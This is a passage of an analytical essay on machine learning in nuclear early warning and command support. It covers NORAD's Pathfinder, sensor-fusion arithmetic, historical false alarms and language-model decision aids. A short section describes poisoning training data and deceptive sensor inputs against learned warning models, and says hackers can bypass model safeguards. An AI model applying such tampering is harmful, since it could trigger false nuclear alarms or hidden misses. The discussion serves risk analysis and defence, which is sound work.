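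Some of the human checks are quite limited. In the regional warning system, which shares satellites and a ground station with ITW/AA, an operator had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander could choose to require only one.

### Pathfinder

The best public record of machine learning applied to North American warning data concerns aircraft. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, began work on NORAD's Pathfinder tool with the database company Kinetica. According to the unit's *2020 Annual Report* (2020), NORAD's staff had been combining and analysing sensor data by hand, which left commanders very little time to respond to a threat.

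According to a 2020 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the prototype took in live radar, aircraft's broadcast positions, flight plans and weather data, and worked out which records came from the same object. An echo that matches a broadcast position and a flight plan is almost certainly an airliner, so the echoes to examine more closely are those that match neither. Kinetica's co-founder, Amit Vij, said machine learning helped filter out weather and clouds, which can look like other objects on a sensor.

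BigDATAwire's *Preventing the Next 9/11 Goal of NORAD's New Streaming Data Warehouse* (2021) describes the main task as classifying objects and the main source as unclassified radar data from the civil aviation authority. Vij counted about 1,000 sources, while officials usually mention "more than 300 sensors". Vij may have counted data feeds instead of sensors.

NORAD's preferred evidence for Pathfinder is a 2015 incident in which a gyrocopter flew into the centre of Washington without being stopped. General VanHerck says in C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) that no single system had fully detected it. When NORAD fed that day's data into Pathfinder, the software detected the gyrocopter easily. The developers also replayed other incidents that NORAD had missed, and the prototype raised alerts where the old systems had not.

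These tests are good evidence that the data contained more than the old software found, but weaker evidence that Pathfinder would have helped at the time, because the testers already knew what they were looking for. NORAD has not said how many birds, balloons and private planes Pathfinder would have flagged in the same data.

The claims about speed have similar gaps. In 2020 the project's director, Colonel Ross Morrell, could offer no figures showing that Pathfinder made the work faster. A few months later Mike Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, said it had "cut minutes off" the roughly twelve minutes NORAD has to decide on a suspected air attack. He gave no measurements, though he may well have been right.

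Part of the gain comes from analysing data that older systems discard. Pathfinder takes in raw radar data before another program has filtered the echoes, according to an Air Force spokesperson quoted in Host's *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort*. VanHerck told reporters that about 98% of the data from the North Warning System, a chain of radars across the Arctic, had gone unanalysed, Defense Daily reported. US forces in the Middle East later used the same algorithms to find drones in radar clutter, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*.

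A newer command system combines hundreds of radar and data feeds in one display. DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024) reports that every NORAD air defence sector in the United States and Canada had the system by September 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine says it uses AI to help staff monitor more information, but doesn't explain which parts use machine learning. According to NORAD's *Canadian air defence sector introduces new cloud-based command and control system*, operators would get a chance to comment on the software before they switched to it fully.

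These tools matter for nuclear warning because NORAD would use them to look for bombers and cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. None of these accounts connects Pathfinder to the missile-warning satellites or to ITW/AA. But Vij said in 2020 that Kinetica would add space surveillance and classified sources, so a connection may exist by now.

### How much a second sensor adds

Bayes' rule gives the value of an alarm. In its odds form, it reads:

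odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm if attack) / P(alarm if no attack)

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely the alarm is when there is an attack than when there isn't.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that, before anyone looks at a sensor, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000. The infrared satellites and the radars each detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions when there is no attack. The likelihood ratio of an alarm from either is then 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. The table shows what would happen over ten million occasions, which would include 100 attacks.

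| Evidence | Alarms from real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Both give an alarm, and their errors are independent | 98 | about 10 | about 91% |
| Both give an alarm, but a tenth of one sensor's false alarms also appear in the other | 98 | about 1,000 | about 9% |

Attacks are so rare that a single alarm, like an alert from forecasting software, is almost always false. If a second, independent sensor also raises an alarm, the attack is probably real. But if the two sensors share even a tenth of their false alarms, the second alarm loses most of its value as evidence.

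Logarithms simplify the arithmetic by turning multiplication into addition, which is why engineers often build fusion software to add log-likelihood ratios. The base-10 logarithm of the odds starts at −5. Each independent alarm adds about 3, so one alarm brings the total to −2, or odds of 1 to 100, and two bring it to +1, or 10 to 1. When a tenth of the false alarms are shared, the second alarm adds only 1, and the total is −1, or odds of 1 to 10.

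Weak sensors can also be useful together because their points add up. A reading that is only three times more likely when a real object is present than when none is adds about half a point. Six independent sensors with such readings would add nearly 3 points, about as much as one excellent alarm. Pathfinder may have found the gyrocopter in roughly this way, by combining data from systems whose individual readings were too weak to report.

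A sensor that detects nothing can also provide evidence. If the satellites give an alarm but the radars detect nothing, the missing detection subtracts about 2 points and lowers the chance of attack from near 1 in 100 to near 1 in 10,000, provided that a radar could have detected the missile. If the radar is broken or the missile is still below its horizon, the chance stays near 1 in 100. Crews therefore need to know what each sensor covers. The 2011 instruction rated coverage by colour, with green for 75% or more of the threat area, so up to a quarter of the area could be unwatched even when the rating was green.

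The prior chance of attack matters just as much. If a crisis had raised it to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would make an attack about as likely as not. The forecasting software described earlier can therefore affect launch warning even if it isn't connected to a satellite. If commanders wrongly believe an attack is likely because of its forecasts, they will find the same flash of sunlight much more convincing.

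### Why independence is easy to lose

The American practice of seeking confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually infrared and radar, is called dual phenomenology. Because the sensors detect different physical effects, something that causes a false alarm in one often won't cause one in the other. Glare can look like a missile plume to an infrared camera but gives no radar echo, and a satellite can confuse a radar but has no plume.

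Two infrared satellites do not provide the same protection. For regional warning, the 2011 instruction called for pairs of satellites to view each area from different angles, which locates a missile better and removes glare that appears from only one direction. But a large fire is hot from every angle, so both satellites could detect it, and an error in their shared processing could affect the data from both.

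Sensors that use different physics are not necessarily independent either. The aurora can disturb infrared sensors and also reflect radar signals. Both kinds of sensor will correctly detect a research rocket like the one that alarmed Russia in 1995. Dual phenomenology confirms that an object is there, but to judge whether it is part of an attack, operators need to know where it is going and remember any notice that announced the launch.

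Even a small overlap between the sensors' false alarms makes two alarms much weaker evidence of an attack. With the illustrative numbers, if one in a hundred of one sensor's false alarms also appeared in the other, two alarms would mean an even chance of attack instead of 91%. Measuring such a small overlap is slow. If engineers collected 300 false alarms from the satellites and found that the radars had shared none of them, they could be about 95% confident that the true overlap was below one in a hundred. At one false alarm in a thousand cases, collecting those 300 would take 300,000 cases.

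Learned software could create this overlap in several ways, most simply through one model trained on both feeds. Such a model has good statistical grounds. Separate detectors each reduce their data to yes or no before anyone combines the results, so two faint signals that both fall below their thresholds are ignored. A joint model can use both signals and, with enough data, learn how the sensors' errors are related and account for it.

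A model that combines infrared and radar data into one score becomes a single point of failure. An unfamiliar input from one sensor can push the score to "attack" even though the other sensor recorded nothing unusual, and there is no longer a separate radar judgement to contradict it. During training, the model may also learn to rely on whichever feed was usually more informative. If that was infrared, the model could treat a weak radar echo as confirmation of an attack already indicated by the infrared data.

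Separate models can also fail together. Engineers need labels for their radar recordings, and the easiest source is the satellites' reports of when launches occurred. A radar model trained on those labels would learn to repeat the satellites' mistakes. Two models trained on launches from the same simulator could share its errors, and a fault in a shared clock, software library or data format could affect both at once.

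A satellite alarm can also make the radar software search one patch of sky with a lower threshold, which finds real missiles sooner but also produces more false alarms. If the radar's false-alarm rate in that patch rises tenfold, to 1%, the radar alarm adds 2 points instead of 3, and the chance of attack after both alarms is about 50%. Hand-written software can do this too, but an engineer can read its rule and correct for it.

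Better accuracy does not necessarily make up for the loss of independence. If learned classifiers cut each sensor's false alarms tenfold, to 0.01%, but the two models shared a tenth of the remaining false alarms, an alarm from both sensors would mean about a 50% chance of attack. With the old sensors, which had ten times as many false alarms but were independent, the chance was 91%. An acceptance test of each sensor separately would still show a large improvement.

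The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that the Chinese military's attempts to fuse data from several sensors, and its emphasis on speed, compromise dual phenomenology and make false positives more likely. This claim is probably too broad about fusion, since ITW/AA also fuses data. The harm comes from fusing data before assessing each sensor's evidence separately, or from acting before the second sensor has reported.

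### Designs that keep the evidence separate

Engineers can use learned models and still keep most of the protection, for example by giving each kind of sensor its own pipeline, with separate training data, code and computers, and preferably a separate team. Each pipeline would record its conclusion before receiving anything from the other. The labels for the radar model would come from a source independent of the satellites, such as the announced times of test launches.

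It would also make sense to keep the old rule-based detector running beside each learned one. This might reveal a faulty model but not a faulty sensor, because both detectors would receive the same sensor data. Separate pipelines also have limits, because separate teams often make similar mistakes on the same difficult cases.

A given score also has to mean the same thing for every sensor. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the events it scores at 90% turn out to be real. Engineers can check calibration for the question "is it a rocket?" because rocket launches are common, but nobody can check it for "is it a nuclear attack?". The software should therefore answer only the first question.

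Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if people forget what share of the training data were launches. Engineers often train on equal numbers of launches and harmless events, which builds in a starting chance of 50%. A score of 99% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99, meaning the sensor readings are 99 times as likely in a launch as in a harmless event. If the real starting chance is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a launch after the alarm is only about 0.1%. Reporting the likelihood ratio instead of the percentage would avoid this mistake, because commanders could apply it to whatever starting chance they thought right.

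The software's scores should also have an upper limit. If a model gives no false alarms in a test of 10,000 harmless events, the test shows only that its false-alarm rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That supports a likelihood ratio of about 3,300 at most. A score that implies a ratio of a million to one would come from the model's own calculations, without support from the test.

The display should show each sensor's result separately, including when they disagree. A single combined score of 1% could mean that the satellites had given an alarm but the radars could not yet observe the area, or that both had detected something faint. An operator would respond differently to each case. The display should also distinguish "no missile found" from "unable to observe", and show whether the two results share any software or data. A joint model could still provide a third result, as long as the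 separate results came first and stayed visible.

Radar cannot detect a missile until it rises into view. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only when two independent sensors have detected a threat. In Blair's timeline, however, the warning teams report their confidence by minute four, and the radars detect nothing until at least minute ten. The two accounts are consistent only if that first report does not count as an alert. Between minutes four and ten, a high confidence score would rest on infrared data alone, even if the software was built to combine several sensors.

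## Past false alarms and how learned systems could fail

American and Soviet warning systems have both reported attacks that were not happening. Four of these false alarms are documented well enough to ask what a learned model would have done. In November 1979 the false data came from an exercise. In June 1980 a broken machine corrupted correct data. In 1983 and 1995 the sensors detected something real (sunlight, then a research rocket), and the warning system misidentified it as a missile. Machine learning is mainly a way of interpreting sensor data, so it could have helped more with the sunlight and the rocket than with the exercise or the broken machine.

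### The exercise data of November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed large numbers of Soviet missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as unmistakably an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a declassified White House file, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

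Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly, as did the Pentagon. Within 60 seconds, officers at both noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing, even though the screen showed an attack. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then, at least ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the President aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert.

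Newspapers blamed the false alarm on a training tape loaded by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data came from software testing NORAD's computers, and NORAD could never reproduce how the data reached the live display. NORAD then moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

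A learned model that estimated the chance of an attack from the same data would probably have made this alarm worse. Since no mass nuclear attack has ever been recorded, its engineers would have trained it on simulated ones, perhaps from the same test software. The test scenario would then have matched the training examples more closely than a real attack could. Separate models for each sensor would have detected no attack, but the existing sensor displays already showed none. The officers caught the error because they had data that did not pass through NORAD's computer.

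### The faulty chip of June 1980

Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again. The next serious alarm came seven months later and had a different cause. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives the sequence. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. When SAC telephoned NORAD, NORAD had no sign of any launch. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screen began to show submarine missiles. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

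To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's crew could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater say only that the command posts recognised the data as false "within minutes". The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and they differed between command posts. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

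One of these alarms nearly reached the President. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 incoming missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. About a minute before he meant to wake Carter, a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, following a memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because the November alarm came later in the morning, and a chip writing twos over zeros could easily produce the number 2,200.

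A learned system for assessing sensor data would have made no difference, because the chip corrupted the messages after NORAD's computers had finished the analysis. A model that monitored outgoing messages might have flagged the strange numbers, but NORAD got the same protection more simply by adding error-checking codes and removing the missile counts from its test messages. A model at SAC that merged the incoming messages into one steady estimate could have done harm, because officers recognised the fault partly from the numbers changing erratically, and smoothing would have hidden those changes.

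### Sunlight on clouds in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking warnings from the Soviet Union's new infrared satellites. The system reported one missile from the United States, then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

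Petrov told TIME that a six-month investigation traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds. The satellites observed American missile fields at a shallow angle, across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the air would absorb most reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculate that the sun, the satellite and the missile field in Montana were aligned that night. They infer that high clouds there reflected sunlight toward the satellite, which can happen near the equinox.

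Petrov had only thin evidence that the alarm was false. He told the Associated Press that he had been only half sure (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). He knew the satellites had flaws, and he thought the United States would never start a war with just five missiles. He also took into account that ground radars had not confirmed a launch. But those radars could detect missiles only in about the last fifteen minutes of flight, so the lack of confirmation after five minutes was not evidence either way. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, said in the same article that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars before retaliating. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden is less sure what they would have done if the sunlight had produced hundreds of reported launches.

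This is the false alarm a learned model would have had the best chance of avoiding, but one trained on the pictures available at the time would probably have repeated it. With several years of pictures from these orbits, a model might have learned that glare from a cloud does not move or brighten like a rocket plume. Few such pictures existed in 1983. The system had entered service in 1982. According to Podvig's 2002 history of the Soviet warning system, the prototype satellites could not observe the American missile fields until 1981, and had probably watched test launches from Vandenberg in California instead.

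A learned system might also have rated an attack far more likely than Petrov did. All five reports had the same cause, sunlight on clouds, so the later ones added little evidence. In the earlier example of combining sensors, the odds of an attack start at 1 to 100,000 and each independent alarm multiplies them by 990. With those numbers, software that wrongly treated the five reports as independent would have put the odds at about ten billion to one.

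The Soviet Union's main remedy, from 1984, was to keep a satellite over the Atlantic that observed the same missile fields from a different direction, so that sunlight could not cause false readings from both angles at once.

### The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, to Russian radars. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the first three stages burned out below the radar's horizon. The empty third stage then coasted into view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would, and the fourth stage flew like a Trident's second. The rocket also dropped its nose cone at about the height a Trident would.

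The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path suited a single missile meant to explode high above the atmosphere and blind the radars before a larger attack. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles would not have ruled this out.

Russian officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it neared its highest point, before ending the alert. Their satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

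Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares widely differing accounts of the danger. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig, the historian of the warning system, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He rates the danger at three out of ten, partly because Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory. Podvig's view deserves more weight because he spoke to people who knew how the system worked.

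A learned classifier would have had the same radar data, which showed little more than altitude and speed. It might have learned that rockets from Andøya are harmless, since scientists had launched many there. That would have prevented this alarm, but the model could then have classified a real Trident fired from a submarine near the island as harmless. The crews needed the launch notice more than a better classifier, though even the notice reportedly gave the place but not the exact time, which depended on the weather.

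### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift occurs when a model receives inputs that differ from its training data. The Soviet satellites had this problem when they moved from watching test launches to watching real missile fields. It affects all warning software to some degree, but engineers can read the assumptions in hand-written rules and check whether they still hold.

Many things could cause such a shift. A new satellite has a different camera, so its images don't quite match recordings from the old one. A rival may introduce a missile that uses a different fuel. In a war, smoke, jamming and nuclear explosions would change what the sensors record at the time the assessment matters most.

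An ordinary classifier also has no way to answer "none of these". It calculates a raw score s for each class it knows and converts the scores into percentages:

share of class i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all classes)

A classifier trained to recognize only Tridents, satellites and aircraft might give an unfamiliar rocket raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. The softmax formula, which converts scores into probabilities, would then label the rocket a Trident with 99.1% confidence. If the rocket matched all three classes much less well, and the scores fell to 1, −4 and −5, the confidence would still be 99.1%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores.

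Engineers can add a separate check that measures how far an input lies from the training data and flags the object as unfamiliar when the distance is large. This would be an improvement, but it works only if the sensor records what is unusual about the object. Russian radars had not tracked a Black Brant before, but their measurements of it resembled those of familiar objects.

### Learning from test launches and simulations

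In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), concludes that AI is most useful where the stakes are low and real data are plentiful, and riskiest where the stakes are high, people have less chance to check it and reliable data about what actually happened are scarce.

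Test launches supply real data, but they usually come from a few sites. If nearly every launch in the training data comes from a test range, a model can do well by learning to recognize the location instead of the missile's plume. It might then give a low score to the same missile launched from a wartime base, which could lead to a missed attack rather than a false alarm. Tests on more launches from the same ranges would not reveal the problem.

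If all the attacks in the training data are simulated and all the peaceful scenes are real recordings, a model can learn to tell them apart by recognising signs of simulation, perhaps noise that is slightly too regular. It would score almost perfectly in testing but might miss a real attack. It would also be very likely to report an attack if exercise data leaked into the warning system, as happened in November 1979. Engineers can reduce this risk by inserting simulated plumes into real recordings and by simulating peaceful scenes too, but they still have to guess how an enemy would attack.

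### Overconfident scores

A model can pass a calibration test and still be badly overconfident about unfamiliar events. For example, a model might label 10,000 test events with 99% confidence. If 9,900 are ordinary, and it is right about 99% of those but only 60 of the 100 unusual ones, its overall accuracy is about 98.6%. It therefore appears overconfident by less than half a percentage point. On the unusual events, however, it is overconfident by 39 points, and a serious false alarm is likely to come from an event of that kind.

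Engineers can find this gap only if they test unusual events separately, so they must decide beforehand what counts as unusual. Many also train several models and compare their answers, because disagreement is often a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Agreement is less informative, since the models may all make the same error.

### Poisoned data and deceptive inputs

The failures described so far are accidental, but an opponent could also cause them deliberately. Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data so that the model later gives a wrong answer in circumstances the attacker has chosen. The model may behave normally the rest of the time, so ordinary accuracy tests are a poor defence. Warning data from a military satellite would be hard to reach, but commercial feeds, shared simulators and models trained elsewhere give an attacker more opportunities. Developers therefore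 need a record of where every part of the training data came from.

A deceptive input changes what the sensor records without altering the model. Decoys and camouflage are old examples. Learned models add a new weakness, because they can respond strongly to details that a person would ignore. In missile warning, such deception has physical limits, because a rocket's heat is very hard to hide and an attacker would have to deceive infrared and radar sensors together.

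An attacker with its own missiles would normally want to hide a launch, since a false alarm might provoke a nuclear attack on it. A third country or a terrorist group might want the false alarm. A rival might also cause many small false alarms, hoping that crews would stop trusting the system.

Recent evidence on how well current models resist these problems is mostly expert opinion. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought that knowledge of how and when models fail was limited and that the risk of poisoning was still high. They also said that hackers could get past the safeguards of even "secure" models almost instantly, which matters more for language models that write summaries than for software that classifies plumes. AI has improved a great deal since early 2025, and newer models may well cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but the military has published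 no figures on how a learned launch detector performs outside its training conditions.

### What learned filters could gain

Supporters of learned software can reply that these four incidents are a poor guide to everyday work. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, or nearly seven a day. They held another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Unlike a model, crews get tired and bored. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that the "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him. A filter that removed nine in ten of the 147 would have left about 15, which officers could have examined more carefully.

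Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. Agahi also suggests that AI could recognise a failing sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. Both are sensible uses, and the second could catch some equipment faults as well as misread events.

The counts from 1979 and 1980 also show the limits of a filter. Only four alarms in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, the more serious kind that brought in senior officers. The exercise data and the faulty chip caused two of these alarms, and no filter on the sensors could have stopped them. In a third, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, an error that a good classifier might have prevented.

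The fourth began in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as training. According to a White House memo released by the National Security Archive, the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Better tracking might have saved a minute or two. GAO thought erroneous launch reports could occur again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

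The alarms that got through a filter would be the ones that most resembled an attack. They would reach crews who had less practice at dismissing false alarms and who, because of automation bias, might trust the software too much. A filter would still be useful, but a fall in the total number of alarms would not prove that the risk of a mistaken launch had fallen.

### Evidence of a net gain

A convincing test would run the learned software and the existing software on the same recordings and count both missed launches and false alarms. It would also include simpler alternatives. The Federation of American Scientists report recommends such comparisons before anyone adds AI to NC3. The history supports this, since a separate test computer, a better message format and a second satellite dealt with the faults behind the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

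The test recordings should include kinds of event missing from the model's training data. Engineers can arrange this by withholding a whole category from training, such as research rockets or the weeks around each equinox, and then testing the model on it. A good model would either classify these events correctly or flag them as unfamiliar.

Serious alarms are too rare for operators to judge the software by how it handles real ones. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, even a model that halved the number of threat assessment conferences would need to run for about seven and a half years to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically clear improvement. Engineers would instead have to introduce faults, such as leaked exercise data or corrupted messages, and measure how quickly crews noticed them with and without the model. These tests would need a separate copy of the system, because testing on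 the live one could cause a false alarm like that of November 1979.

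## Software that summarises the attack and proposes responses

Once warning officers judge an alarm to be real, someone has to tell the President what is happening and what the options are. In Blair's timeline, the STRATCOM commander has about a minute for this briefing, enough for around 150 words at normal speaking speed. Decision-support software could help prepare it, but the term covers very different jobs, from calculating when a warhead will land to suggesting targets for retaliation. The table ranks four of these jobs by how much judgement they leave to the software.

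| Task | Inputs | Output | What the software has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating tracks and impact times | Satellite and radar measurements | Where and when each warhead will land | Very little, because physics supplies the answer |
| Summarising reports | Sensor reports, intelligence, the state of US forces | A short briefing | What to leave out |
| Forecasting an adversary's reaction | Doctrine, past behaviour, current moves | Likely responses, perhaps with probabilities | What another government wants and fears |
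| Generating or ranking responses | The President's aims, target lists, available weapons | Options with their expected consequences | Which outcomes matter most |

### Impact times and summaries

According to Saltini and colleagues, existing software calculates each missile's path, impact point and time to target as soon as sensors report a launch. Other tools compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help assess whether the alarm is genuine.

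Measurement is the main source of error in predicting where a missile will land. A missile with a range of 10,000 km is travelling at about 7.2 km per second when its engines stop. An error of 10 metres per second, or 0.14%, in the estimate of that speed moves the predicted impact point by about 60 km. In the first minutes, software may therefore be unable to tell an attack on a missile field from an attack on a city an hour's drive away. Later radar measurements reduce the error. A trained model would add little, and there is no public evidence that anyone uses one for this.

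Machine learning is well suited to summarising. Large language models, which are trained on text to write, summarise and answer questions, can process hundreds of reports in the time an officer needs to read one. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists summarising documents among the ways such models might support strategic decisions in future. There is no public confirmation that any such model summarises missile warnings or helps brief a President on a nuclear attack.

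Language models sometimes produce statements that have no basis in their sources. If a briefing contains 20 statements and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%. An officer with enough time can catch an invented number by checking the original report. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to them.

A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose three reports that Russian missile crews have left their base all come from one intercepted telephone call. A summary that begins "several reports indicate" makes one piece of evidence look like three. KGB headquarters had a similar problem with cables that repeated newspaper stories. The software could state the origin of each claim, but that would use up some of the roughly 150 words the commander gets.

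### Forecasts and ranked options

To forecast an opponent's reaction, governments mostly rely on intelligence analysts and wargames in which people play the other side. *Managing Escalation* points out that planners can run many more wargames with language models than with people.

Running a simulation many times can make its forecast look more exact than it is. If the simulated opponent retaliates in 300 of 1,000 crises, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points either way. But that margin applies only to the estimate of how often that model retaliates when given that prompt. If the model retaliates more often than the real government would, another 10,000 runs will shrink the margin without correcting the error. Nobody can check the forecast against real cases, because no country has fired a nuclear weapon at a nuclear-armed state.

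Ranking responses requires a value judgement as well as a forecast. A very simple program might score each option like this:

score = targets destroyed (%) − w × chance of further escalation (%)

The weight w is the number of percentage points of target destruction that offset a one-point rise in the risk of escalation. Suppose option A destroys 90% of the targets with a 40% chance of escalation, and option B destroys 60% with a 10% chance. A ranks higher if w is below 1, and B if w is above 1. Data cannot determine w, because it depends on what the President is willing to risk.

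The ranking also depends on the forecast. If w is 0.9, A leads by 54 to 51, but if the real chance of escalation after A is 50% instead of 40%, B leads by 51 to 45. A display that listed only "A, then B" would hide both the weight and the doubtful forecast. The problem is worse with a language model, because there is no w for an officer to find and change. The priorities behind its ranking come from its training and the wording of the prompt.

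Saltini and colleagues describe software in command centres such as those of STRATCOM and NORAD that quickly presents options and their consequences, but they don't say that it uses machine learning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon tested five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023. The test concerned military planning in general. An Air Force colonel on the testing team said the military could deploy the technology "in the very near term".

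### Adaptive planning

In adaptive planning, planners revise prepared strike options as information arrives. Suppose one option aims two warheads at a garrison of truck-mounted missiles, and new satellite pictures show that the trucks have left. Planners must decide whether the garrison is still worth hitting and where the trucks have probably gone. They then choose weapons that can reach the new location, check the timing, estimate casualties and submit the revised option for approval.

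Saltini and colleagues expect software to rank targets by threat, importance and position. It might also propose moving a weapon from one target to another. After a strike, it would use pictures of the damage to revise the list. They say that armed forces in Ukraine and Israel already use AI this way, though with conventional weapons.

Much of this does not require machine learning. Ten weapons can be matched to ten targets in about 3.6 million ways, and ordinary optimisation programs can handle such problems. Machine learning is more likely to supply the inputs, such as an estimate of where the trucks are now. If an image model gives an 80% probability that they are in a particular wood, that figure has to be passed to the optimiser, or it will treat the location as certain.

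Software advice comes closest to targeting when it takes the form of a revised strike option. People still have to work out how to respond to a summary or forecast, whereas a revised option already names the weapons, targets and times and needs only approval. Saltini and colleagues think AI may even prepare "technical firing solutions", which targeting officers would review before use.

The President approves an option as a whole. If software has changed the targets inside an option since someone last explained it, the President could order a different attack from the one intended, even though humans gave the order and carried it out. The officers who review the changes are the main protection against this. They could examine every change a week before a crisis, but very few in the few minutes between the first detection and the President's briefing.

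### What American officers have asked for

While he commanded STRATCOM, General Cotton gave the fullest public account of what it wanted. In October 2024 he told an intelligence conference that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools", and that it must never let AI make the decisions.

Cotton was more specific the next month, in remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). If a President asked for something new, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He wanted help processing surveillance data and tracking the state of his forces, and he ruled out anything like the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

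Handling surveillance data and force status is mostly summarising, but turning a President's wishes into workable strike options within minutes is adaptive planning. Cotton's separation of planning from decision-making fairly describes who gives the order, but the planners decide which options the President can choose from.

Cotton also wanted research into the risks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024) reports that he named cascading effects between models, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Indirect integration may be the hardest of these to control, because a general-purpose tool that summarises intelligence for a whole headquarters could influence a nuclear decision even if nobody installed it for that purpose. According to Saltini and colleagues, Cotton's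 March 2025 statement to the Senate was STRATCOM's first with a section on AI and NC3, and in it he called AI "central" to modernising data processing, information-sharing with allies and decision support.

Air Force and Space Force officers discussed the same subject on a 2025 panel that TWZ attended. Major General Ty Neuman, head of plans at the command that runs the bombers and land-based missiles, cared most about speed. He wanted AI to pick the fastest and most secure route for a message from the President to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs and study cyber threats, with robust testing and oversight.

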